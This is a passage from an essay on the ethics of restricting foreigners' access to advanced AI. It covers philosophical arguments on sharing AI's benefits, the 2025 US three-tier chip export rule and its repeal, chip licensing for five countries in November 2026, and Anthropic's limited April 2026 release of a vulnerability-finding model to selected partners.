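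Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged against the gain, and that even these sums are small next to the possible benefits for humanity. But a principle that requires giving up a billion dollars whenever the benefit is large enough is no longer the modest one that most people accept, and it comes close to the demanding theory Gabriel and Kasirzadeh wanted to avoid. The philosopher Richard Miller, whom they cite, holds that the absolute size of a sacrifice always matters.

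A better reply is that building a model and sharing it have separate costs. The developer has spent the training money whether or not anyone in Kenya uses the result. Sharing the model adds the cost of computing power for the extra users and any sales the developer loses as a result. These costs can be modest, especially if the users pay. But sharing can also create danger, which may be serious if it gives an attacker the means to shut down a hospital. Beneficence therefore includes an exception for security, but the exception depends on how much danger the access would add. For Fable 5, the public evidence suggested that access would add very little.

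### The luck of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a rich country. Luck egalitarians object to this kind of unchosen disadvantage. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that access to major technologies is a major reason some countries are richer than others, so whoever controls the next one can narrow the gap or widen it. They conclude that fortunate people and institutions have a responsibility to narrow it.

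This argument applies to every major technology for as long as birthplace shapes people's prospects. It avoids disputes over history because it does not depend on who or what caused the inequality. One objection is that money would do as well, and a family in Malawi might prefer cash to a chatbot. The paper's answer is that rich countries are not transferring enough money to equalise anything, and that technology changes what people can earn later. That reasonably supports using technology as one means among several, but it also implies that cash would satisfy the claim.

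Luck egalitarians compare people's whole lives, and a citizenship limit need not make those lives less equal, even though most people acquire their citizenship at birth. The June order denied Fable 5 to Norwegian bankers but, on paper, left it available to unemployed Americans in West Virginia. An egalitarian might find that rule arbitrary, but it did not favour people with better prospects.

The argument is much stronger against limits on poor countries, such as the American chip controls on companies based in Haiti and the Central African Republic. People there already have some of the worst prospects in the world through no fault of their own, and making it harder for their companies to buy advanced computing adds slightly to that disadvantage.

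### The shared stock of knowledge

Companies that build AI depend on other people's work, including the binary logic of Gottfried Leibniz and George Boole, generations of publicly funded research and an enormous quantity of writing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance a global tree of knowledge. They cite the sociologist Robert Merton's account of the norms of science, under which people who use shared knowledge should also add to it. In their view, a company that has relied so heavily on this inheritance owes humanity something in return.

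Robert Nozick raised a well-known objection to arguments of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street. You have enjoyed listening but never asked for it, and Nozick denies that you owe them a day of your time. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers, unlike the passive listener, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale to sell something made from it. This is more like recording the neighbours' broadcasts and selling the tapes.

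The argument also concerns people alive now, because AI depends on miners, teachers, electricity workers and taxpayers in many countries. Sahebi and Formosa stress that much of the mineral extraction and low-paid data work takes place in poorer countries, whose people may miss out on the benefits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions a related argument, that humanity as a whole created the "data commons" on which developers train their models.

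Probably not everyone contributes. A newborn has not, and the residents of a remote island may not have either. The paper's reply is that nobody could measure each person's contribution, so the fairest practical course is to let everyone benefit. This is a rule of thumb more than a proof, but it is good enough for judging nationality limits, because every sizeable country has contributed something. Chinese mathematicians and French novelists, for example, have both helped produce the material the models learned from.

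So this argument, unlike the one from human rights, also applies to prosperous foreigners. Volvo gave its seat belt to the world, and its former car business is now among the companies that Anthropic's rule excludes. But a contribution earns a return, which need not be access. Someone who helped to pay for a brewery may deserve a share of the profits without deserving access to the cellar. Many contributors have also had some return already, through wages, sales or the use of earlier inventions. The argument shows that a country may not keep everything for itself, but it doesn't settle how much more the country owes.

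### Inventors and investors

The Declaration and the Covenant recognise a right to share in science, but they also protect inventors by recognising authors' "moral and material interests" in their scientific work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people who contribute more may deserve more, and that effort and investment should earn a fair return, but they reject a moral right to exclusive benefit.

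Libertarians sometimes derive a right to own inventions from self-ownership: you own yourself, so you own your labour and what you make with it. But owning yourself mainly concerns you, while owning an invention places a duty on billions of other people not to copy it. Libertarians need to explain how your work could impose that duty on them, which is harder when other people's work also went into the invention.

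Investors can argue, more practically, that fewer people would risk money on new inventions if every successful one had to be given away, and that foreigners would lose along with everyone else. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts that patents encourage research, but adds that they can direct money away from diseases of the poor and put essential medicines out of reach. Investors need a reward large enough to justify the risk, but that is much less than permanent control. England's Statute of Monopolies of 1624 allowed patents of 14 years, whereas the Chamberlens kept their forceps secret for about a century.

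These arguments give little support to governments that impose nationality limits. Many of the foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 in June were paying customers whom Anthropic wanted to keep. Respect for inventors and investors was a reason to let the company sell to them, and the same is true of Nvidia's chips. A government that forbids a sale overrides the wishes of both the owner and the buyer, so it has to justify the ban on grounds of security or some other public interest.

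A company that sets its own limit is in a different position, since businesses normally have some freedom to choose their customers. Anthropic's ownership rule also cost it revenue, so greed is a poor explanation for it. But the freedom to choose customers has limits, which a hotel would exceed by turning away guests of one nationality, and it weakens further when the product becomes hard to do without.

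### Do duties of equality stop at the border?

Statists, who hold that distributive justice applies only among people who share a state, would object to much of this. On Thomas Nagel's view, an unequal distribution of AI between Americans and Nigerians may be regrettable without being unjust, because they live under no common legal order.

But Nagel also accepts a duty to relieve extreme suffering abroad, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote him to support their argument from human rights. A statist can accept a modest duty of beneficence too. Statists have to reject only the luck argument, because it treats unequal prospects as unfair wherever they occur. They could accept or reject the argument from shared knowledge. It depends on a duty to give a fair return for a contribution, which can bind people who share no government, but a statist may say that ordinary trade has already provided that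 return.

The authors respond that justice can have several sources, some tied to the state and others not. This seems right, and it narrows their disagreement with Nagel. Under the Central Claim, everyone should benefit significantly, while Nagel denies a duty to make shares equal. The two sides agree about helping a child who will die without a cheap drug, but they still differ over foreigners who are poorer than Americans and not in great need.

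Statism also does not clearly justify the treatment of foreigners who live in the restricting state. A French engineer in San Francisco obeys American law and pays American taxes. The government does not act in her name quite as it does for citizens, but it does coerce her. A theory that ties fairness to life under a common legal order gives her a better claim than a compatriot in Lyon, but the June order treated them both alike.

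### Benefit without access

A mother in a difficult labour needed to survive the birth, but she did not need to know how to make forceps or be allowed to use them herself. The same distinctions apply to AI. One person may hold a model's weights, another may have an account, and a third may take a medicine that the model helped to design without having heard of the model. The Central Claim concerns the good that reaches people. It is described as largely "mechanism agnostic", meaning that it sets a goal without prescribing how to reach it.

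They also think that when a technology can cause serious harm as well as good, some restrictions on sharing knowledge may be necessary, and that its owners can deliver the benefit through safer products and services. They would restrict uses that threaten human rights, such as surveillance by authoritarian states. Their argument does not establish that foreign intelligence services, or even all harmless foreigners, have a right to a model that can break into computers.

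A state that refuses access can therefore still honour the claim, and it has several ways to do so.

| What the state or company shares | What an excluded person gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines designed with AI | Better health | The price is too high, or nobody works on diseases found mainly in poor countries |
| Software patches for weaknesses that AI finds | Safer phones, banks and hospitals | Local organisations are slow to install them |
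| Money | Whatever the person needs most | Officials keep it, or the donor stops paying |
| Supervised services, such as a medical model that a vetted hospital runs | Help with a particular problem | The provider can withdraw the service at any time |

Biologists already benefit from an AI model without having to run it. Google DeepMind's free database contains the model's predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

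*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a proposal for American policy, lists ways a provider could adjust a supervised service to the risk. It could offer a narrow model built for one purpose, or a general model one to three generations old. It could also monitor use, limit the speed or keep the power to cut off access. A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risk of misuse, so the decision would depend on the model rather than on who wants it.

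The distinction between benefit and access also limits what a security argument can justify. The fear that a foreign user might attack a power grid is a reason to refuse her the model, but not a malaria drug that the model helped develop, because the drug can't be used in such an attack. A government that withholds both needs a separate justification for withholding the drug, and it will rarely have one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument therefore condemns restricting access to the model only when none of its benefits reach people abroad, whether through trade, aid or any other route.

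Some benefits do strengthen a rival, however. A government that receives money for its hospitals can spend more of its own on its army. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, but concedes that the distinction is blurry. Medicines for civilians and patches for common software are safer to share with a hostile country than cash. Patches are hard to confine to one country anyway, because a phone maker normally sends the same patch to all its users.

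But sharing benefits such as cheaper vaccines cannot answer every complaint about a nationality limit. The foreign engineers at Anthropic who lost access to their own work in June complained that the US government had treated them worse than their American colleagues for no good reason, and only treating them better could put that right. For them, and for researchers whose careers depend on using the best models, access is most of the benefit.

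### Where the comparison with forceps fails

A rival surgeon with forceps could take the Chamberlens' patients, and a rival carmaker with Bohlin's seat belt could build a safer car, but neither could use the invention to attack another country. The Chamberlens had a commercial reason for secrecy but no public one. Their case is therefore more relevant to hoarding for profit than to withholding a dangerous tool, and a defender of nationality limits can consistently condemn what they did.

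The comparison does apply to the harmless uses of AI, which are probably the great majority. A model that reads chest scans is much more like forceps than like a weapon. But one general model may both read the scans and write the software for an attack. If the developer can separate the two uses, by blocking dangerous requests or offering a medical version, then keeping the medical use from foreigners starts to resemble what the Chamberlens did. If the developer can't, the security argument applies to both uses until it can.

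The Chamberlens' story also shows how a supervised service can fall short. The family shared the benefit of its forceps without sharing access to them, since the mothers it treated were helped by an instrument they were not allowed to see. But one family could attend only so many births, so women elsewhere benefited little. A supervised AI service can reach far more people, because a single model can serve millions at once. It should still be judged by how many people it does reach, and a scheme that lets three hospitals in Nairobi use a medical model has not yet done much for Kenya.

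Shorter delays are also easier to justify. The Chamberlens' secrecy delayed mothers' access to forceps by about a century. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by only months in cyber skills, an exclusion in that field may delay foreigners by months. Even a short delay can matter a great deal to a patient who needs a treatment this year, or to a company whose competitors already have the better model.

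### Proposals for sharing AI's benefits

Refusing access is much easier to defend when something else is offered instead, so it matters whether anyone is really offering it. Dennis and colleagues describe three things that could be shared: the resources for building AI, such as chips and training data; access to finished systems; and the money those systems earn. Sharing resources does the most for a country's independence, but doing so widely is dangerous because it lets other people build powerful systems. Sharing money carries the least risk of misuse and lets people choose what they need, though it does little for a country that wants to take part in developing AI.

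Price and poor infrastructure may keep more people from AI than any nationality limit. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Moderate use of Anthropic's Claude through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. Prices have since fallen for models of a given ability. But about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Removing a country from a list of restricted places would do little for most people without a reliable connection.

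Markets may solve part of the problem. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, and they admit that special schemes could be redundant if AI keeps spreading like this. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns, however, that private companies may not set prices that poor users can afford, and may restrict access to stop rivals from imitating their models. It suggests an international body to bring advanced AI to people the market does not serve.

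*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further in separating benefit from access. It proposes that a single international organisation develop the most advanced AI, under a treaty that entitles every member state to a share of the benefits. Most members would not see the internal research, but the economic gains and greater safety would give them a reason to join. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines sharing money and technology with stopping the spread of dangerous abilities.

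Promises of money have a poor record. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI once had a version of this, which capped investors' returns and entitled a non-profit to the rest, but it removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Governments have not done much better. In 2023, only 5 of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI, which would face the same difficulty.

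A government that denies people access to advanced AI because of their nationality, but promises them a share of the benefits, should expect doubt until those benefits arrive. A vague promise of future cures does not compensate a clinic for losing a useful tool today. The government could earn some trust by paying in advance, signing a treaty or letting an outside body check what it delivers.

Even a promise that the donor keeps can become a means of control. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries may come to rely on a foreign AI system for public services, and that its home government could threaten to withdraw it unless they adopt certain policies. The events of June 2026 showed how quickly such a system can become unavailable. A powerful state could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions.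 That offer should not count as sharing a benefit, because the other country would be making concessions for something it would have had anyway.

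## The 2025 US plan to sort countries into three tiers

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The June 2026 order excluded people and Anthropic's ownership rule excludes companies, but the AI Diffusion Rule sorted whole states, so the main objections to it concern what states owe one another.

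### How the tiers worked

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted companies from 18 places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said it chose them because their governments had measures to stop advanced technology from reaching rivals, and because their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served interests they shared with the United States.

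The most restricted tier was Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, which stayed under the existing strict controls. Every other country, including India and Luxembourg, was in a middle tier with quotas. BIS set the quotas in units of processing power, which the table converts into Nvidia H100 chips.

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit | Rough number of H100s |
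|---|---|---|
| One organisation buying without a licence | 26.9 million units a year | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in the country together | 790 million units for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government gave Washington security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion units | 100,000 |
| Each data-centre company that BIS had approved | 5.06 billion units by 2027 | 320,000 |

The figures of 50,000 and 100,000 come from a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and the other figures are calculated from the same chip's rating.

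India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same national quota as Poland, Kenya and Luxembourg. Kenya was unlikely to reach the quota, because 50,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, more than 1% of the country's annual output. Poland could have afforded its quota and might have wanted more within a few years. India was more likely than Kenya or Poland to use up its quota, because it has several very large companies.

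A middle-tier country could still have had far more computing power than its national quota allowed, provided that Washington approved of the companies that owned it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips going to an approved company did not count against the quota. A single approved Indian company could have installed six times India's quota, and several such companies could operate in one country. American cloud companies could get a broader approval that let them put up to 7% of their worldwide computing power in any one middle-tier country.

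Even the basic quota was about 25 times the number of chips that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, enough to train a capable national model but not one of the best. BIS set the limits for approved companies about 12 months behind the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, so that companies based in middle-tier countries would stay about that far behind.

### The control on model weights

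The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. No known open-weight model had reached that threshold at the time. Companies based in the favoured countries were exempt if they met security conditions. Officials would normally refuse licences to everyone else. BIS reasoned that a thief who copied the weights once could keep the model's full abilities forever.

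The rule placed no new restriction on using such a model over the internet. *Silicon Borders*, an essay in the Cairo Review's 2025 issue *The New Frontier*, wrongly says that the rule kept frontier models from users in certain countries. A hospital in Nairobi could still have used Claude through Anthropic's servers, but it could not have kept a copy of the model on its own servers.

Two other exemptions made the 2025 control on weights more careful than the June 2026 order. The 2025 control did not cover closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, because anyone could already download something better. It also let companies based in the United States or the favoured countries share the weights with their own foreign employees, whom the June order shut out.

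### Reactions and withdrawal

The tiers divided the European Union, with 17 of its 27 members in the middle tier, according to *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* from CEPA, a Washington think tank. Those 17 included every country that had joined since 2004, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* from the Polish research institute PISM. The Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* (2025) reported that the European Commission quickly expressed concern.

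Officials in Poland, a close military ally of the United States, were especially offended. President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland was in "the second basket of countries" (translated by Small Wars Journal). A deputy minister called the limits a long-term problem for the country's AI industry, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025).

The analyst Antonia Hmaidi told Euronews (2025) that the choice of European countries was "baffling". She guessed that the US had left out those with less advanced AI industries. She thought this short-sighted, because a country like Portugal, which had no use for huge data centres in 2025, might want them five years later.

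Experts also warned that the quotas could send buyers to Chinese suppliers, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). That was unlikely to happen soon. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* judged that China's Huawei was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia and could not make enough chips to replace it. But it described how the middle tier would adapt over time as a greater concern.

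The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so the quotas' effect on smuggling was never tested. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Officials stopped enforcing the rule long before they repealed it, and eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exception for favoured countries was still in the federal code in August 2026.

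### Five countries in November 2026

The chip rule of 19 November 2026 finally repealed the three-tier plan, but it also brought back country sorting on a small scale. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and that BIS's stated reason is the risk that chips sold to buyers there might end up in China.

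This is a better reason than the Diffusion Rule offered for limiting Portugal. In 2025, BIS had already cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A licence also lets officials look at each buyer, whereas a national quota would turn away an honest buyer once others had used it up.

The rule exempts buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The security argument for this is that American prosecutors can reach Microsoft's executives much more easily than a Malaysian company's. The same reasoning would support exempting a Malaysian company that offered regular audits and named an American representative who would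 be liable for any breach. Unless foreign companies have a way to qualify like this, the exemption protects American cloud companies from competition as well as protecting chips from smugglers. It also doesn't cover German or Japanese companies in Malaysia, even though the 2025 rule had treated companies from both countries as safe.

### Are the gains from trade fair?

*Silicon Borders* argues that restrictions like these are unjust to poorer countries even when their real target is China. One of its arguments comes from Aaron James, who in *Fairness in Practice* (2012) treats international trade as a shared practice that countries take part in to raise their incomes. James thinks trading countries should divide the gains equally, after adjusting for factors such as population and level of development, unless an unequal division favours the poor. He criticises global patent rules on this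 basis, because they benefit countries that own many patents and leave the others worse off.

The Diffusion Rule fits this complaint in some ways. It made no adjustment for countries' circumstances, giving India and Luxembourg the same quota, and it would have kept the best computing power in countries that were mostly rich already. American companies would still have sold chips and AI services to the middle tier, while companies in those countries would have had more trouble competing with American ones.

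The plan's defenders can reply that the tiers sorted states by the risk of leakage, and that fair trade does not require selling to someone who will pass the goods to a dangerous third party. This reply is strong, and it works better for states than for people, because a government can reduce the risk by hiring more customs inspectors, while a traveller cannot change where she was born. If a government does this and Washington then moves the country up a tier, Washington has rewarded something relevant that the government controlled.

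Leakage, however, explains only part of the rule. Goods move between Germany and Poland without customs checks, so a smuggler could have bought chips in Germany, which the rule favoured, and driven them to Poland, which it did not. The test of shared interests was about friendship more than border security. The rule also required American companies with the broader approval to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, which would have limited how much they could put even in Britain or Japan. BIS openly counted American technological leadership as a security interest, and this requirement makes most sense as a way to preserve that leadership.

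James's argument is therefore weak against licences for countries with a real smuggling problem. It is much stronger against requirements that mainly kept computing power in American hands, and against the exclusion for American buyers in November 2026. Anyone defending those parts has to argue that an American lead makes the whole world safer. That is also the argument for denying chips to China, but it is harder to make about Poland, because nobody feared that a Polish AI laboratory would help China's army.

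### Is refusing to sell coercion?

The essay also draws on Laura Valentini, who argues in *Justice in a Globalized World* (2011) that coercion needs a justification that those subject to it could accept as free and equal persons. She counts a system of rules as coercive if it foreseeably and avoidably limits people's freedom to a significant degree, compared with what they could do without it. Much of the world economy is coercive in this sense, and so was the quota on chips.

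One objection is that refusing to sell something isn't normally coercion. If a baker won't sell you bread, you are no worse off than if the bakery had never opened. By the same reasoning, Poland has no complaint when the United States withholds chips, because Poland has lost only a chance to buy them.

But in this case the baker wants to sell, and someone else has forbidden it. Nvidia opposed the limits on its sales, which the US government backed with criminal penalties. The rule also covered chips made outside the United States with American technology, wherever they were going. Since Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan, American officials were restricting what a manufacturer in one country could make for a customer in another. Using threats to stop a trade between two willing parties is a much more plausible example of coercion than simply refusing to sell.

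Thomas Nagel would probably reply that it hardly matters whether the policy counts as coercion. In *The Problem of Global Justice*, he considers immigration laws, which governments certainly impose on foreigners by force. He argues that a state doesn't owe foreigners the kind of justification it owes citizens, because it doesn't claim to act in their name or ask them to accept its laws as their own. The policy only has to respect their basic human rights. The US doesn't claim to act in the name of Poles when it makes export law either, and a quota of 50,000 chips doesn't violate their human rights.

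Critics such as Arash Abizadeh object that this is backwards, because it implies that a conqueror who never claimed to represent his subjects would owe them less than a government that did. Nagel can reply in part that conquest violates basic rights whatever the conqueror claims. But the objection still shows that, under his theory, a state owes little to outsiders whose choices it seriously limits without violating those rights.

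Valentini and Nagel partly agree about the Diffusion Rule. Valentini accepts some coercion, and a reasonable Pole could accept preventing the spread of weapons as a reason for it. Nagel would still object if a sudden restriction shut down systems that a hospital needed to keep patients alive. They disagree about the cases in between, such as a quota that deprives Poland of an industry without threatening lives. Only Valentini would require a reason for the quota that takes Polish interests as seriously as American ones.

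### Interdependence and unfair rules

The essay takes its other argument, which compares AI infrastructure to a natural resource, from Charles Beitz. His *Political Theory and International Relations* contains two arguments that the essay treats as one. The first is that no country deserves the oil under its soil, so countries that didn't know where the oil was would agree to share its value. This does not apply well to chips, which thousands of engineers had to invent and make.

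Beitz's second argument, based on trade and investment ties, fits better. Under it, Rawls's principles would apply worldwide, so inequalities would be acceptable only if they benefited the world's worst-off people. Few products depend on international cooperation as much as an AI chip, which an American company designs and a Taiwanese one manufactures with Dutch machines. But apart from China, the countries most involved in making it were almost all in the favoured tier. If a country's claim depends on how much it contributes to the supply chain, Kenya has one of the weakest. Beitz wrote in 1983 that duties of justice across borders do not depend on how much countries trade. That position avoids this result but gives up the argument the essay uses.

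John Rawls rejects Beitz's conclusion. In *The Law of Peoples*, he imagines two countries that start equally rich. One decides to industrialise and save, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first to benefit the second, since each was free to choose. He also thinks a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. *Silicon Borders* similarly says near its end that AI infrastructure is valuable mainly to countries with institutions able to use it well.

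This argument is a reason to reject a Polish demand for a share of Silicon Valley's profits, because Poland could have invested in AI earlier, but not a reason to reject a Polish request to buy chips with Polish money. Rawls's example assumes that the slower country remains free to change its mind and catch up, and the quota would have limited that freedom. Rawls also wanted fair standards for trade between peoples, and corrections if their shared institutions had unjustified distributive effects. A statist in his tradition can therefore reject global equality and still think the quota needed a good security reason.

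In their fifth argument, which they call global economic justice, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that the rules of the world economy and its legal system help cause global inequality, so new technologies arrive in a world that is already unfair. Thomas Pogge has long argued that governments that impose unjust rules owe something closer to repair than to charity. If he is right, the statist reply is much weaker, because the duty to repair an injury does not depend on sharing a government with the person injured.

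However, the argument is stronger for some middle-tier countries than for others. Leif Wenar, whom they cite, criticises the rule that lets whoever controls a territory sell its oil, which has enriched dictators and impoverished their people in several African countries. They also cite research on how multinational companies shift profits to places with low taxes. Luxembourg has gained from that practice, so it can hardly demand more chips as compensation. Poland has grown much richer under the same world trading rules since 1989. Poor countries have the strongest claims, but the quota was seldom their main obstacle. Most of them would gain more from cheap services, electricity and money than from a larger quota, and individuals there have claims to AI's benefits whether or not their country can buy chips. The argument therefore supports giving poor countries extra help, but it does little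 to justify abolishing tiers altogether.

### Living under someone else's power to cut you off

Philip Pettit's republican theory leads to a different complaint. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose kind master never interferes. Pettit denies that the slave is free, because the slave can do as he likes only as long as the master allows it. For Pettit, freedom is the absence of domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your choices. *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) extends this idea to states, which can dominate each other without using military force.

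On this view, the power of officials in another country to set, change or abolish Poland's quota was a bigger problem than the quota's size. CSIS described the rule as keeping chips abroad "tethered to U.S. regulatory oversight". *Silicon Borders* gives a more alarming example of dependence, Ukraine's reliance on the satellite service Starlink at the front. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, has said the whole front line would collapse if he turned it off, and the United States has reportedly used that dependence in negotiations.

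The objection applies to favoured countries too. Britain was in the top tier in 2025, but British users lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, whatever its alliances. By this measure, the Diffusion Rule was better than what followed. It set out quotas through 2027 and how a country could double them, invited comments and gave companies four months to prepare, while Lutnick's letter did none of this. Abolishing the tiers gave countries like Poland more chips but no more control over the supply.

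One objection is that every importer depends on someone, but a seller's power is more worrying when buyers have nowhere else to go and nobody can make the seller explain itself. Japan buys almost all its oil from abroad, yet few people would say that each of its suppliers dominates it. It can turn to another supplier if one becomes unreasonable, and contracts and trade treaties restrain them all. Buyers of the best AI chips have had only one real source, and trade treaties let governments make exceptions for security.

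Nagel's theory offers only a limited answer to this objection, because Pettit is not asking for equal shares. The objection is also a problem for Rawls, whose principles for relations between peoples begin with respect for their freedom and independence. A statist who thinks justice belongs within states has good reason to care whether one state can disrupt another's hospitals and banks at will.

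The objection supports firmer commitments to countries that America encourages to depend on it, though it does not show that America must sell chips to everyone. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce invited companies to offer complete packages of American AI technology to foreign partners (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). The deadline for proposals was 30 June, so the department was still accepting them when it cut off every foreign user of Fable 5. A government that encourages dependence in this way should promise to give advance notice except in emergencies, to give reasons, and to accept some form of outside review. It could put those promises in a treaty, which would be harder for the next administration to withdraw than a regulation.

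### National AI projects

A country that does not trust such promises can try to build its own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think this is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states, partly because the cost of frontier AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a government that could just afford to train a frontier model today would need 8 to 43 times as much money three years later. Few governments could sustain that increase, and if a project fell behind, hospitals and companies would use foreign models anyway.

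Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, its weights would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips, and running it would require some additional memory. Any single organisation in the middle tier could have bought 1,700 chips a year without a licence, enough to run about 40 copies. Those copies could keep a tax office and some hospitals working if an American company switched off its service, but they would not be enough to serve a whole population.

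Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments combine several such measures by keeping some computing power at home to run models, holding open-weight models in reserve, negotiating guarantees of access to closed ones, training their own specialists and sharing facilities with their neighbours. They also stress ordinary computer security, since basic failings still account for most successful break-ins. These measures would make a sudden loss of access less damaging, which is most of what Pettit's argument requires, though they would not make a country independent.

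Keeping open-weight models in reserve also has weaknesses. The strongest ones are now Chinese, so a country that uses them to avoid depending on Washington depends instead on companies in Beijing and Hangzhou to keep publishing. A downloaded model will become outdated, and its successors may be closed. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the reserve is also more exposed to political pressure than many people assume.

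Countries' dependence on the United States for chips is more lasting. The United States cannot easily take back a chip from a data centre in Warsaw, but it can refuse to sell the next generation. It can also make it difficult for countries to pool their quotas. If ten African countries had wanted to build one large data centre in Kenya under the Diffusion Rule, only Kenya's quota would have applied, and the other nine would have gone unused unless the US government approved the company running the centre.

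## The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5 that was already expert at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations rather than selling it to the public. It wanted them to repair their systems before criminals and hostile states obtained something similar. Anthropic selected partners by organisation, not by nationality, but the first ones it named were all American. People and businesses elsewhere, including European banks, faced the same danger with less help.

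### Who received the model, and when

On 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named eleven partners, all with headquarters in the United States. They were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered participants up to $100 million of free use. Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, 27 years old, let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, a system known for its security, just by connecting to it.

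Access did not follow national borders exactly. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The US Federal Reserve, which had joined the Treasury in warning the heads of America's largest banks about the model, did not have access for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it in April while other federal agencies were still asking for access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so foreign governments had reason to wonder how it was using the model.

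Requests from abroad began within days. Indian payment companies wanted access to check their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) that all relevant institutions should have access, partly to avoid distorting competition. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, wanted European companies to be able to protect themselves, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). Japan's three largest banks asked the visiting US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, for access, and the American side signalled that it would consider the request favourably, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*.

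The US government influenced who got access to the model. Anthropic expected to give British financial institutions access within a week of 16 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). But at the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more companies and organisations, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. On 29 May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model but that access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026).

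On 2 June Anthropic announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided that each met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). India was one of the countries, according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic declined to name the organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check how it had chosen them. The US order barring foreigners from Mythos 5 came ten days later. Some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

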